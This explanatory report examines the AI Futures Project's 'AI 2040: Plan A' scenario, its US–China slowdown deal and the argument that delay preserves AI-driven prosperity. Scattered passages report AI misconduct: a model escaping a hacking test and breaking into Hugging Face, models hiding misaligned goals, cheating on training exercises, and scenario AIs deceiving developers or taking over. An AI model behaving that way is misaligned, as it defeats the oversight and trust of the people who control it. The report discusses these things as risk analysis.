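# The argument in AI 2040: Plan A that slowing AI protects prosperity

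## The AI Futures Project and its July 2026 proposal

The AI Futures Project is a small US research nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about the future of AI. On 9 July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which six authors recommend that the United States and China make a deal to slow AI development. Their main concern is superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. In its post announcing the paper, the group put the arrival of superintelligence at 2040 with the deal and 2030 without it.

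AI 2040: Plan A argues that slowing AI as it proposes would not leave people poorer. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told the news site Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." In the paper's scenario, the economy grows far faster during the slowdown than any large economy does today.

### The group and its authors

Kokotajlo used to do governance research and scenario planning at OpenAI, and he called for more openness from the leading AI companies when he left. In 2021 he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a forecast of the next five years of AI, which the AI Futures Project judges to have held up well. The group gets most of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor. It became widely known in April 2025 with *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which forecast a race to superintelligence within a few years. Vice President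 JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look*, published the day *AI 2040: Plan A* came out.

Thomas Larsen, who previously founded an advocacy organisation, the Center for AI Policy, is the lead author of Plan A, though Kokotajlo gives many of the interviews about it. Ryuta Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide written for a Japanese consulting firm, reports from the scenario's credits that Larsen started the project and had the final say on its content, while Kokotajlo supplied many of the core ideas and wrote a large share of the main text. Romeo Dean, who specialises in AI chips, led the economic modelling, so the growth figures are largely his work. Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead forecast AI capabilities for the group. The sixth author, Ryan Greenblatt, is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

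Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, co-wrote *AI 2027* but is not an author of *AI 2040: Plan A*. In his blog post *Introducing Plan A*, he explained that he wrote somewhat less of the new scenario, and that staying off the list of authors left him freer to discuss it. He added that the post gives only his opinion, without the group's official endorsement. That caveat is easy to miss because Alexander makes the case for Plan A as a route to prosperity more vividly than the scenario's front page does.

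### The terms of the debate

An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress that occurs once AI systems do the AI research themselves. Each generation of systems would speed up the work that produces the next, so progress that used to take years could take months. In the authors' account of an unrestrained race, as Hamamoto relays it, AI takes over coding in early 2030, and research on AI software then runs at five times its present speed. By early 2031, slightly later than the round date in the launch post, superintelligence exists and the research runs 10,000 times faster than now. Kokotajlo personally expects an earlier start. He gave even odds that AI research would be fully automatic by the end of 2028 in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in late July for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit.

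Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. *AI 2040* states on its front page that the industry has no remotely adequate plan for controlling superintelligent systems. The AI Futures Project, which published it, does not expect humans to keep control if the race continues. The project also fears that, even if alignment succeeds, a tiny group of people or one person would command the world's only superintelligences for some months and could use them to take power.

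Compute means the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI. It matters to the proposal because governments can count it. Alexander points out on Astral Codex Ten that only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them. Most of the finished chips sit in data centres that are too large and use too much electricity to hide. Software has none of these properties, so AI 2040: Plan A builds its deal around hardware.

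Degrowth is the view that economies should deliberately stop growing or shrink, usually for environmental reasons. In political arguments about AI, people use the word more loosely for any wish to hold a technology back. Alexander uses it this way when he describes his own unease about slowing AI, and Kokotajlo was responding to this looser sense in his remark to Semafor. Accelerationists, by contrast, think AI should advance as fast as possible.

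### What the deal involves

In the scenario, 2027 and 2028 look much like the present, but with richer AI companies and more disruption at work, and AI becomes the main issue in the 2028 presidential election. In 2029 the new president proposes a deal and China accepts. Each side declares its chips and admits the other's inspectors, and both stop training new AI systems for about six months while they set up ways to check on each other. The deal can work without mutual trust. Chinese leaders sign because they share the worry about losing control of AI and are behind in the AI race. Other countries join later.

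Research resumes in 2030. Through the early 2030s the two governments raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they pause at top-expert AI, systems about as capable as the best human experts, and put vast numbers of these to work on alignment and many other tasks. Around 2040, once regulators are very confident in the results, development continues to superintelligence. Alexander describes the 2040 date as partly a matter of "narrative flow". He would have governments wait until 2100 if the research took that long, and 80,000 Hours notes that the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment stayed unsolved.

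The first of Plan A's four principles for the years after the deal is to buy time. Governments forbid intelligence explosions so that AI improves each year at a pace closer to its historical one, and they slow it further whenever they aren't confident that the next step is safe.

The second, total research transparency, means that companies publish nearly everything about how they build their systems, though conversations with customers stay private. Kokotajlo described it to Axios as "everything but the model weights", which are the numbers that make up a finished AI model. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes that, to a first approximation, anyone could see whatever any AI researcher can see and run whatever experiment any AI researcher can run. She considers this central to the scheme because the signatories do not decide in advance what to prohibit.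 They watch each other's research, object to what frightens them, and negotiate over whether to ban it. Each country still regulates its own companies, and Kokotajlo has complained about critics who think he wants a single global regulator.

The third principle is broad diffusion, in which dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders so that nobody has a monopoly on the most capable AI. Kokotajlo sees this more as a consequence of the first two principles than as a separate policy, since rivals can catch up with a leader that publishes its methods and is not allowed to race ahead.

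Reversible progress addresses a problem that the other three create. The world keeps building data centres while the deal lasts, so if the deal collapsed after some years, the race would restart with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much compute and run even faster than the one the deal had prevented. AI 2040: Plan A therefore proposes making the new data centres easy to destroy. Each side might hold a kill switch for the other's, or each might build in a third country within its rival's reach, with American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal failed, both sides would lose the new machines and return to roughly where they started, without bombing each other's territory. The paper calls this mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine.

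### The alternatives

The authors set Plan A beside four other courses that an American president might take in 2029:

- Plan B: the United States sabotages China's AI programme and spends the extra lead on safety.
- Plan C: American developers slow down a little, by no more than their lead over China allows, which means a few months.
- Plan D, for "default" or "do nothing": companies and countries keep racing to superintelligence at close to full speed.
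- Plan S: governments shut down the development of more advanced AI altogether.

Plans B, C and D all end in some form of race. In the authors' short scenarios for these plans, negotiations with China fail because the US government will not let Chinese inspectors verify American compliance. The authors treat only Plan S as a serious competitor. By Hamamoto's account, they are sympathetic to it and think it might even be better than Plan A, but they expect an agreement that freezes AI to break down within a decade or so, with less alignment research done in the meantime.

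### What the authors recommend and what they predict

*AI 2027* was a forecast, and its authors wrote that it was not a recommendation. By contrast, the group recommends Plan A, which the launch post describes as "what we think should happen, not what will happen". 80,000 Hours reports that the authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of happening. Hamamoto, working from one of the scenario's supplements, reports that five of the authors give it a 3 to 15% chance, and that all five consider Plan D the most likely course, at 25 to 50%.

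The AI Futures Project wrote its policy proposal as a story because it believes most AI policies prove unworkable when someone tries to describe, year by year, a plausible world in which they succeed. In *Plan A*, a post on further research published the day after the launch, Larsen (2026) calls such scenarios "prescriptive" rather than predictive and asks others to write competing ones.

On its front page, the AI Futures Project calls Plan A "primarily" a recommendation. It recommends that governments carry out the plan but does not expect them to, and it says the effects that follow in the story "are predictions". Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that, apart from the key recommendations listed in a supplement, readers should by default treat everything as a prediction of what would happen if governments adopted those recommendations.

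The growth figures in AI 2040: Plan A are predictions rather than recommendations. Nobody in the scenario aims for a particular growth rate, although governments agree to limit growth once it becomes very fast. The authors produced the figures by running the deal through an economic model they built. A reader who finds the figures incredible is therefore disputing a forecast, and the authors cannot defend them as only a description of what they would like to happen. The authors think the deal will probably never happen. This is not evidence against the figures, which forecast what would happen if it did, but it makes them hard to test.

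Some parts of the scenario mix recommendation with prediction. Kokotajlo's example is the citizens' dividend, a regular payment to every person that shares out the gains from AI. Plan A recommends paying this dividend and sending part of it abroad. In the story, foreigners receive much less than Americans, which is a guess about what American politics would allow; Kokotajlo would prefer equal payments in the long run. The American government's conduct is a different kind of mixture. Alexander explains on Astral Codex Ten that the writers chose to have the United States make only good choices in the story, while every other country has to behave believably. The predicted effects therefore depend on years of competent American policy after the treaty is signed, as well as on the treaty itself.

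The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that many people struggled to tell which parts of the scenario were the authors' aims and which they had included for realism. Richard Ngo, who helped to critique the drafts, made the same complaint in print. Kokotajlo acknowledges that the group saw the problem before the launch, and he feels "a bit bad" that it did not do more about it.

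## What the authors said, and how it differs from AI 2027

### The Semafor interview

Semafor published an opinion column on Plan A by the journalist Reed Albergotti on 10 July 2026, the day after the launch. Albergotti quotes only four sentences from Kokotajlo, two of them about growth. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo said. "But if you want to actually benefit from that growth and abundance ..."

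Kokotajlo assumes here that the growth is coming and says people will enjoy it if they get past the dangers. He doesn't mention slowing AI, let alone say that it would make the economy grow faster. Someone could agree with his whole statement and still think the dangers are small, or prefer another way of handling them.

The idea of selling AI safety through prosperity came from Albergotti. He wrote that the AI safety movement had so far "used fear as a motivator", and gave *AI 2027* as his example. He wondered whether a more optimistic message about AI and prosperity "might be a better sales pitch, or at least lead to better outcomes", and put this to Kokotajlo. In Albergotti's paraphrase, Kokotajlo replied that the group had set out to analyse the problem carefully, not to win people over. "Probably we'll tick off a lot of people due to clumsy framing," Kokotajlo said. He hoped that "more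 savvy people" would take inspiration from the group and come up with something "really compelling and inspiring".

The contrast between prosperity and panic comes largely from the reporter, Albergotti. Kokotajlo did not say that his group had given up one message for the other. He expected the group's presentation to annoy people and left the inspiring version to somebody else. Albergotti closes by writing that, "in other words", AI safety and rapid economic growth "can be the same thing". This sounds like a summary of Kokotajlo's view, but he makes no claim that strong in the four sentences.

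The growth Albergotti describes comes from the scenario itself. He was not persuaded by the plan and thought its politics read "a bit like a fairy tale". He is imprecise about the pause, which he says lasts a couple of years. That matches neither the six-month halt in 2029 nor the much longer stop at top-expert AI.

Kokotajlo's answer about analysis and persuasion needs some qualification, because the authors evidently do want to persuade people. He told Lawfare that *AI 2027* "blew up bigger than expected" and that the group decided to build on that success with another big scenario. On the new scenario's front page, the AI Futures Project says it wishes "to advocate for something that is actually good". Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten shows that the team also edited with readers in mind. He had called the right speed of AI progress the "Golden Path" until "more dignified" colleagues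 took the name out. Someone warned him not to use the term "UBI", for universal basic income. The team also moved its ideas about who should get how many galaxies out of the main text, for fear of putting off policymakers in Washington. But the edits Alexander describes made the scenario more sober, and none moved prosperity closer to the front.

### Purpose and opening lines

*AI 2027* says, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." In a footnote, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors explained that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation, hoping to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. They wrote that they were emphatically not doing this, because "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass!"

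The AI Futures Project planned to recommend policies before the public had responded to *AI 2027*. In a box just before the scenario's two endings, it announced in 2025 that later work would set out its policy recommendations, and that these would be "quite different from what is depicted here". Plan A followed fifteen months later. In the meantime, the lack of recommendations drew criticism, and Mowshowitz counts it as a strong objection that *AI 2027* offered no practical path forward. The AI Futures Project therefore had more than one reason to write a plan, and no evidence suggests that it did so because it thought fear had failed as a message.

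*AI 2027* opens less grimly than readers who know it by reputation would probably expect. It predicts that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade will exceed that of the Industrial Revolution, but doesn't say there whether the impact will be good or bad. Kokotajlo and colleagues then cite the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who all expected artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) within five years, and quote OpenAI's Sam Altman on the "glorious future". In the foreword to the PDF edition, they warn that society "is nowhere near prepared" for superintelligence, though they don't mention extinction there or in the opening.

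Plan A says in the second sentence of its front page that *AI 2027* predicted "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power", then presents its own plan as a "positive vision for what should happen instead". Further down the page, the AI Futures Project calls the present situation terrible and writes that it "could easily get us all killed". It refuses to support a course with "a scarily high chance of leading to human extinction or global dictatorship". It also guesses that the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind understand the danger and are going ahead regardless, perhaps because each thinks he is the lesser evil.

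AI 2040: Plan A opens by summarizing its scenario in four actions: humanity delays superintelligence, makes AI research public, lets dozens of companies catch up, and accepts mutually assured compute destruction. These first lines don't mention economic growth. The closest they come to promising prosperity is the phrase "a flourishing future", which could mean many things. The launch post's subtitle promises even less, calling Plan A "The least bad plan we currently know of". The AI Futures Project explains that it worked through the details to avoid "high-level abstractions like doom or utopia".

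### Storylines and endings

*AI 2027* is the story of a fictional American company, OpenBrain. During 2027, its AI systems take over its research, China steals one of the systems, and staff find signs that the newest, Agent-4, is deceiving them. A committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain returns to a weaker system that people can monitor more easily and builds stronger ones from there.

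Plan A develops an option that the governments in *AI 2027* considered and dropped. In the slowdown ending, American and Chinese diplomats meet in December 2027 and discuss pausing AI development, merging their research or setting up an international regulator. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe how inspectors and tamper-resistant hardware could check what each side's chips were doing. But neither government wants to appear to give in, and neither fully trusts the technology to catch cheating, so they do nothing. In Plan A the two governments reach a deal in 2029, before either has superintelligence.

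| | *AI 2027*, race ending | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | *AI 2040: Plan A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence arrives | Late 2027 | April 2028 | 2040 |
| Deal with China | 2029, a sham that two misaligned AIs arrange | July 2028, after the two sides' AIs bargain | 2029, between governments |
| Boom begins | Around the end of 2027 | 2028 | Early 2030s |
| Who controls the most capable AI | Nobody; the AI pursues its own goals | A committee of ten to twenty executives and officials | Dozens of companies, under national regulators |
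| What happens to people | Almost all die in mid-2030 | They grow rich but depend on the committee | They grow rich before superintelligence exists |

The slowdown in *AI 2027* delays superintelligence by a few months, while Plan A delays it by about ten years. Mowshowitz likens *AI 2027* to Plan C, one of five plans the authors compared in 2026, in which American developers use up their small lead over China working on safety. When OpenBrain's superintelligence appears in April 2028, some of the company's safety researchers beg for more time because AIs wrote most of the tests that are supposed to show it is safe. OpenBrain presses on because its Chinese rival is close behind. Plan A is meant to give researchers in that position more time.

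Like Plan A, *AI 2027* includes a hopeful future, which it describes in its slowdown ending. By 2029 the world has fusion power, flying cars, clean and safe cities, and cures for many diseases. A basic income and foreign aid have made poverty "a thing of the past", even in developing countries, and people soon begin to settle the solar system. In its short summary, the AI Futures Project describes "a period of rapid growth and prosperity".

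The race ending in AI 2027 also includes an economic boom. By 2029 there are cures for most diseases, poverty has ended, and the Dow Jones index has passed one million. In mid-2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons, because people have become an obstacle to its expansion. AI 2027 describes the economy of 2028 in nearly the same words in both endings. GDP growth is "stratospheric", tax revenues rise as quickly, and politicians are unusually generous to people who have lost their jobs. The two passages differ only in the name of the AI that advises the politicians, and in the race ending that AI is secretly working against them.

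This passage helps explain why Kokotajlo told Semafor that anyone who wants to "actually benefit" must avoid the risks. His group had already made that point in story form in 2025. In *AI 2027*, the wealth arrives whether or not humans are still in control, so a boom is no evidence that they are safe. In the race ending, people have about two years to enjoy it.

The authors presented AI 2027's slowdown ending as their best guess at how humanity might "muddle through" with luck, hard work and decent people winning the power struggles, not as a goal. They wrote that it rests on optimistic assumptions about alignment. Wealth inequality soars in this ending, and even the richest tycoon ranks below the small circle that controls the AIs. The authors leave open whether that circle ever gives up its power. Mowshowitz compares the ending, which the authors used to show that a good outcome was possible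 in theory, to a "hail mary pass", the long, desperate throw at the end of an American football game.

Plan A and AI 2027 both end with enormous trust in AIs and a move into space. As Alexander tells it, around 2040 governments in Plan A give fully aligned AIs the final say over things like nuclear weapons, so that nobody can use them in a coup, while human leaders keep running everyday policy. The AIs then develop into superintelligence and help plan humanity's future among the stars. Unlike AI 2027, Plan A reaches this point only after vast numbers of top-expert AIs have spent years working on the alignment problem under close guard, and many companies and countries have reached the same level of technology.

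### Where the economic gains come

The largest economic difference is the timing of the boom. In *AI 2027* the boom depends on superintelligence, or something very near it, and gets a few paragraphs towards the end of each branch. In Plan A it comes in the 2030s, from AI no more capable than the best human experts, while the deal is in force and superintelligence is still years away. People can therefore become rich before anyone has to take the risk of trying to control a superintelligence. Albergotti's column doesn't mention this change in timing, although it does more than any choice of tone to connect slowing AI with prosperity.

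*AI 2040: Plan A* also gives the economy more space than *AI 2027* did. The supporting research for *AI 2027* covered timelines, the speed of takeoff, compute, AI goals and security. *Plan A* lists three supplements under economics, and Alexander describes the middle years of its story as the authors' "pleasant fantasy" about all the problems that top-expert AIs would solve.

Their requests to readers also changed. In 2025 they invited people to argue with the forecast and planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. In 2026 they want governments to put something like Plan A into effect soon, because they don't know how much time is left. They ask critics to compare it with other actual plans, not with "some hazy but pleasant fantasy" in which nobody faces a hard choice. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) list more practical requests in a write-up of Kokotajlo's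 late-July interview with 80,000 Hours. Engineers can build devices that check compliance with a deal. People in policy can work for chip tracking, whistleblower protections, or a rule that AI companies use 80% of their compute to serve customers and no more than 20% for research.

### Whether the group set out to protect growth

Kokotajlo expected AI to cause an economic boom well before he had a plan to recommend. In May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, asked him how a society in which people lose their jobs to AI could get richer. Kokotajlo answered that AI would do the work better, faster and more cheaply. He said that each replacement hurts the worker and benefits the employer, but that across the whole economy businesses become more productive and cut their prices. "G.D.P. goes to the moon," he said. He expected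 workers to protest, and companies and governments to "buy them off with handouts". He also called the events of *AI 2027* "quite bad for humanity".

By 2026 the handout had become the citizens' dividend, which rests on much the same forecast of rapid growth that he gave Douthat.

Alexander gives the most direct account of the group's motives in his Astral Codex Ten post. In the last part, he argues that Plan A should please accelerationists, because powerful AI would create enough wealth to satisfy everyone even at the slower pace. But he says the plan meets their wishes by "wholly a coincidence", and that nobody else on the team "seemed that interested in it". His colleagues were trying to work out what gave humanity the best chance of survival. They asked him to stress that the pace is provisional. If safety turns out in the 2030s to require slower progress, they will recommend it, and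 they would recommend speeding up for the same reason.

The authors therefore predict that Plan A will bring prosperity, but they don't make prosperity a condition of the plan. If the plan and growth came into conflict, they would give up growth. An accelerationist who accepted Plan A for the wealth would have no assurance from them that it would come on schedule.

"Coincidence" is probably too strong a word, though. Alexander is being playful (he goes on to credit "divine benevolence"), and his own account of the plan gives reasons why safety and growth would go together. The authors expect a deal that freezes AI to collapse, so they let AI advance to the level of top experts fairly quickly, and systems that capable would transform any economy that used them. Mowshowitz relays their reasoning that governments that want to hold an agreement together also have to "give people a dividend of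 sorts". On this reading, the growth is a by-product of choices the authors made for safety, and sharing it helps the deal last. That still fits what Alexander says about motive, since the plan could have come out this way even if nobody on the team cared about pleasing accelerationists.

### How the news presented it

Axios got the first look at Plan A and headlined its article "New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence". It summarized the advice as "slow everything down" and did not mention growth or abundance. The authors it interviewed spoke cautiously. Kokotajlo said that a delay "gives society more time to prepare". Larsen spoke of a "really scary status quo" and wanted the change to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

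A day later, Semafor told readers that the plan was "far from anti-AI propaganda" and focused on the growth it describes. The two outlets also differ over work. Axios lists massive job loss among the problems a slower timeline would reduce, while Semafor's Albergotti is pleased that the scenario drops the idea that replacing human labour leads to economic ruin. Both views fit the scenario, in which slowing AI spreads job losses over more years but doesn't prevent most of them. By Rodriguez and Cox's account, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, and the dividend gives the rest an income.

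Both outlets had spoken to Kokotajlo about the same text, and each reported something that is in it. A casual reader's impression of the authors' message would have depended a good deal on which article they saw.

Mowshowitz expected the warning to travel further than the growth. Most people who come across Plan A will never read it, he wrote, and will know it through a few sentences. Mowshowitz predicted which points they would talk about, from most to least:

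1. The world should slow down AI development.
2. To do that, it should make a deal with China.
3. Someone should monitor the world's main stocks of compute.
4. The plan relies on mutually assured compute destruction.
5. Things will still happen extremely fast, with vast economic growth before superintelligence arrives in 2040.

Growth comes last in Mowshowitz's list, in the same item as speed. He thought the Axios summary "not technically wrong" but open to an obvious misreading, presumably that the authors want AI, or even the economy, to stand still. He already had the Axios article when he made the list, so it can't count as a test of his prediction. Albergotti's Semafor column counts against the prediction, because it put growth near the top and covered chip monitoring in half a sentence.

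An exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces shows how the short version can obscure the rest. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok asked whether the best plan was still to pause and work out what to do later. Larsen replied that this was not the plan, and that the group recommends "scaling quickly" to AI as capable as top experts and pausing only then. Tabarrok answered, correctly, that the group's own list of recommendations starts with buying time, which is why Larsen had to point out that the plan also involves scaling quickly.

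The authors also decided against an executive summary, saying in the launch post that summaries don't do the work justice. That is a reasonable view for analysts, but leaving out a summary gives reporters more say over what the public hears. A reader who posted *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* much preferred the new scenario to *AI 2027*, but complained that it had no executive summary and was too long for all but the most committed.

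Mowshowitz thinks the scenario would have spread better with less growth in the 2030s, and believes the group kept the high figures because it expects them to come true. If the group had wanted to win people over with economics, it would probably have chosen lower ones. The high forecast makes the plan harder to believe for some of the people a message of prosperity is supposed to attract.

### How far the message changed

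The authors' message changed in two ways between 2025 and 2026. They now recommend a course of action, as they had said they would, and they now expect much of the wealth to arrive before superintelligence. Their view of the danger is the same, and Albergotti's column greatly exaggerates their turn from fear to optimism.

Kokotajlo's interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded less than three weeks after the Semafor piece, supports this. When Luisa Rodriguez asked him for the principles of Plan A, he went through all four without mentioning growth. He discussed abundance later, when she asked what living through 2036 and 2037 would be like. He said life would be "pretty great for people materially", with new robot-built homes and very cheap goods, but he also expected massive social disruption.

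He was no less worried about the risks. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt Plan A, and Rodriguez and Cox report that he compared this to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". He prefers the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse. When asked whether humanity would solve alignment given enough time, he said it probably would if it carried out Plan A really well. But overall, he thought it would not solve these problems in time, "and that's why I'm so worried."

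## Why a delay could protect the benefits

Kokotajlo told Semafor that anyone who wants AI's growth and abundance has to avoid the risks. He didn't explain there why avoiding them should take ten years, or why the growth would still be available afterwards. His longer interviews and the scenario's front page fill in the missing steps. Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. Superintelligence is near. If governments do nothing, companies will probably build it within a few years.
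2. A race to build it would probably forfeit the gains, because humans would lose control of the AI or a few people would use it to seize power.
3. Time lowers that risk.
4. The gains are so large that people can wait for them and still receive most of what they would have had.

Someone who accepts all four should want to slow down even if they care only about wealth and medicine. Lawfare summarized the case more mildly when it introduced its interview with Kokotajlo, saying the delay is necessary so that the disruption from highly capable AI doesn't outweigh the benefits.

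### The evidence that superintelligence is near

On the scenario's front page, the AI Futures Project writes that AI companies will probably build smarter-than-human systems within 1 to 10 years. If the companies needed the full ten years, superintelligence would arrive in 2036 without a deal, and a deal aimed at 2040 would delay it by only four years.

Kokotajlo expects it towards the early end, and he gave 80,000 Hours two main reasons. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a human would need to do the coding tasks that AI agents can finish on their own. That time has grown exponentially for years. *AI 2027* predicted that it would start to grow even faster, and Kokotajlo thinks this is happening, although METR has more or less stopped publishing scores because the models have become too capable for its test.

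Kokotajlo's other reason is the growth in AI companies' revenue. He estimates that AI able to automate the whole economy would eventually earn about $40 trillion a year. Its developers would earn much less when they first built it, perhaps $1 trillion to $4 trillion a year, because they would still need to make enough copies and sell them. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its recent pace, it would reach $10 trillion in two years. Kokotajlo doesn't expect that, but he notes that even OpenAI's slower growth, with revenue tripling every year, would lead to very high revenue by the early 2030s. This is weaker evidence than the METR trend because revenue also rises when more firms buy the same kind of system, so a company could become enormous without building anything that can do every job.

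He adds that predictions that deep learning will stop improving have a terrible record. Critics used to say it couldn't manage causal reasoning or common sense, and within a couple of years it managed both. The one remaining limit he takes fairly seriously is that AI needs many more examples than a person to learn a new task. He thinks this will hold back AI research less than other work, because companies can record thousands of their own researchers and easily check whether an idea produced a better model.

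### What a race could forfeit

People could lose the benefits of AI in two ways. If AIs escape human control, there may be nobody left to enjoy the wealth. If a few people use obedient AIs to take power, the wealth will still exist, but everyone else will depend on their generosity for a share of it.

Kokotajlo worries more about loss of control. He and his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, discussed a recent incident in which OpenAI gave one of its most advanced models a very hard hacking test. The model found unknown flaws in the software around it, got out of the test environment and broke into a separate company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers. Kokotajlo said that AIs had done each of these things before, but never all together. He expects later systems to fail more ambitiously, because companies will train them to pursue larger aims than a test score, such as running a business or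 winning a war.

He thinks speed makes this worse. During a race, people would be supervising AIs that did research too complicated for humans to follow and were based on methods other AIs had invented a week earlier. An AI that noticed its goals differed from its developers' might hide the difference until it no longer needed to. Developers usually learn by watching things go wrong and fixing them, which they can't do if a failure stays hidden until it is too late.

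On the seizure of power, he argues that ordinary people have political influence partly because governments need them to work and fight, not only because they vote. Once AIs do both, citizens become "just mouths to feed", and their rulers have less reason to care about them. Meanwhile, AIs from one to three companies might have taken most of the jobs, and those companies might be choosing the AIs' values in private.

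Kokotajlo compared AI with nuclear weapons, which very rarely harm the country that owns them, and said that AIs turning on humans is "more likely than not under current conditions". This is his judgement rather than the output of a model, but about 100 tabletop exercises run by his group, in which people play the roles of governments, companies and AIs, lend it some support. Most begin a few months before AI research is automated. They usually end about a year later with superintelligent AIs that could easily take over if they wanted to, because the human players have put them in charge of more and more things to beat each other. But whoever plays the AIs decides whether they are misaligned, so the games can show how people might hand over control but not what real AIs would do with it.

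### How time lowers the risk

Kokotajlo compares safe AI to a safe car, which costs more than an unsafe one because it needs seat belts and airbags. Safe AI also takes longer to develop. Today's models do much of their reasoning in written words, which people can read and check. A model that reasoned in its own internal code, which researchers call neuralese, might be five times as efficient but would be much harder to monitor. A company in a race would have a strong reason to switch to neuralese, while one with more time could accept the slower method.

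In his other example, which is already happening, some of the companies' training exercises are impossible to solve honestly, so a model can earn its reward only by cheating. The companies know this and try to weed out the bad exercises, but they don't make it their first priority because they are racing.

Kokotajlo doubts that these gains would be enough for human researchers to solve alignment in a decade by themselves. He hopes they could use the decade to make expert-level AIs honest enough to help, then put a billion of them to work at 100 times human speed. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours shutting down advanced AI development, doubts this would work. Mowshowitz quotes him as expecting humans who work on alignment with AIs to "converge on wrong answers". Kokotajlo partly shares the worry. He thinks that if Plan A failed, the most likely cause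 would be regulators approving a dangerous system they believed was safe. He thinks this would be most likely in the first years of the deal, before regulators had gained experience.

The roughly ten exercises that started from an agreement like Plan A went much better on average. In about two that failed, governments capped the compute that companies could use for AI development but couldn't see what they did with it. Alignment research made little progress for some years, so the delay brought almost no benefit despite its drawbacks. A new administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AIs took over.

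Waiting also has dangers, as Alexander explains on Astral Codex Ten. The deal might fall apart, as arms control agreements often do. Plan A estimates that inspectors could find about 98.5% of existing chips, and a government that hid the rest might use them to start an intelligence explosion after somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and software might eventually let someone train a dangerous AI on equipment too small to track. The world would also still face the risks of nuclear war and engineered pandemics, without the help a superintelligence might give. Alexander pictures the risk from AI falling during the delay and the other risks rising until the two are equal, after decades but not centuries. The premise that time lowers the risk is therefore more plausible for a ten-year delay than for a fifty-year one.

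### Alexander's two fast futures

Alexander had despaired about AI for a year or two before Plan A. He thought an uncontrolled race would end in oligarchy or extinction, but he also thinks holding back technology has historically been one of the worst bets a society can make. He writes that even a little of this causes preventable poverty and death.

Alexander came to accept slowing down because he expects powerful AI to create a "massive surplus". He addresses the economist Tyler Cowen and the investor Marc Andreessen, who both want faster progress. He argues that even with a delay, Cowen would get triple-digit growth in the 2030s, where he might want double-digit growth, and Andreessen would get a cure for cancer by 2035, where he might want one by 2050. Alexander sees the choice as one between two fast futures, rather than between a fast future and an ordinary one: "nanobots eating the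 solar system in 2033 vs. cancer cures in 2035".

Kokotajlo made the same point to 80,000 Hours, saying that AI at about the human level is weak enough for people to control and strong enough to transform the economy. If the world can "hit that sweet spot and stay there", he said, it gets many of the benefits with few of the risks. This matters a good deal for the fourth premise because Plan A delays superintelligence by ten years but expert-level AI by only about five, from 2030 to the mid-2030s. A cancer patient who needs only what expert-level AI can discover would face the shorter delay.

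Alexander's offer is less generous than it looks if you don't share his forecast. He compares his own forecast for Plan A with Cowen and Andreessen's forecast for unrestrained AI. People who expect only moderate progress from AI would expect a slowdown to make it slower still. A reader of Astral Codex Ten, describing two people, explained the misunderstanding well. One expects some good thing in 2045 and wants to speed up to get it by 2040. The other believes that it would come in 2033 but that something else would kill everyone in 2032, and so wants to slow down and get it in 2036. They argue about speed, even though the one who wants to slow down expects to get it sooner.

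### A break-even calculation

The calculation below shows how large the losses from waiting can be before a delay stops being worthwhile. It is this report's own, not the AI Futures Project's. Let *p_r* be the chance of catastrophe if the world races, *p_s* the chance if it slows down, *T* the length of the delay in years, and *d* the share of the remaining benefits lost with each year of waiting. The calculation assumes that a catastrophe destroys all the benefits and that the two paths otherwise lead to the same outcome.

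Racing then preserves a share of the benefits equal to 1 − *p_r*, on average. Slowing preserves (1 − *p_s*) × e^(−*dT*), which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, reduced by the cost of the wait. Slowing is better when

*d* < ln[(1 − *p_s*) / (1 − *p_r*)] / *T*

Kokotajlo supplies rough values for both risks. He puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15%, and "more likely than not" means at least 50% for the race. With a delay of ten years, the threshold is ln(0.85/0.50)/10, or about 5.3% a year. It falls steeply if racing is less dangerous than he thinks:

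| Risk if the world races | Risk if it slows | Highest yearly loss at which slowing still wins | Total loss over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 0.6% | 6% |
| 30% | 15% | 1.9% | 18% |
| 50% | 15% | 5.3% | 41% |
| 70% | 15% | 10.4% | 65% |

If racing carried a risk of 15% or less, no costly delay would be worth it.

Kokotajlo's two figures measure slightly different things. The 15% covers total catastrophe of any kind, while the figure for racing covers only AIs turning on humans and leaves out a dictatorship run with obedient AIs. Adding that danger to the racing figure would raise the threshold. Kokotajlo also offered the 15% only as "something like" the group's number, and said that his co-authors' answers differ.

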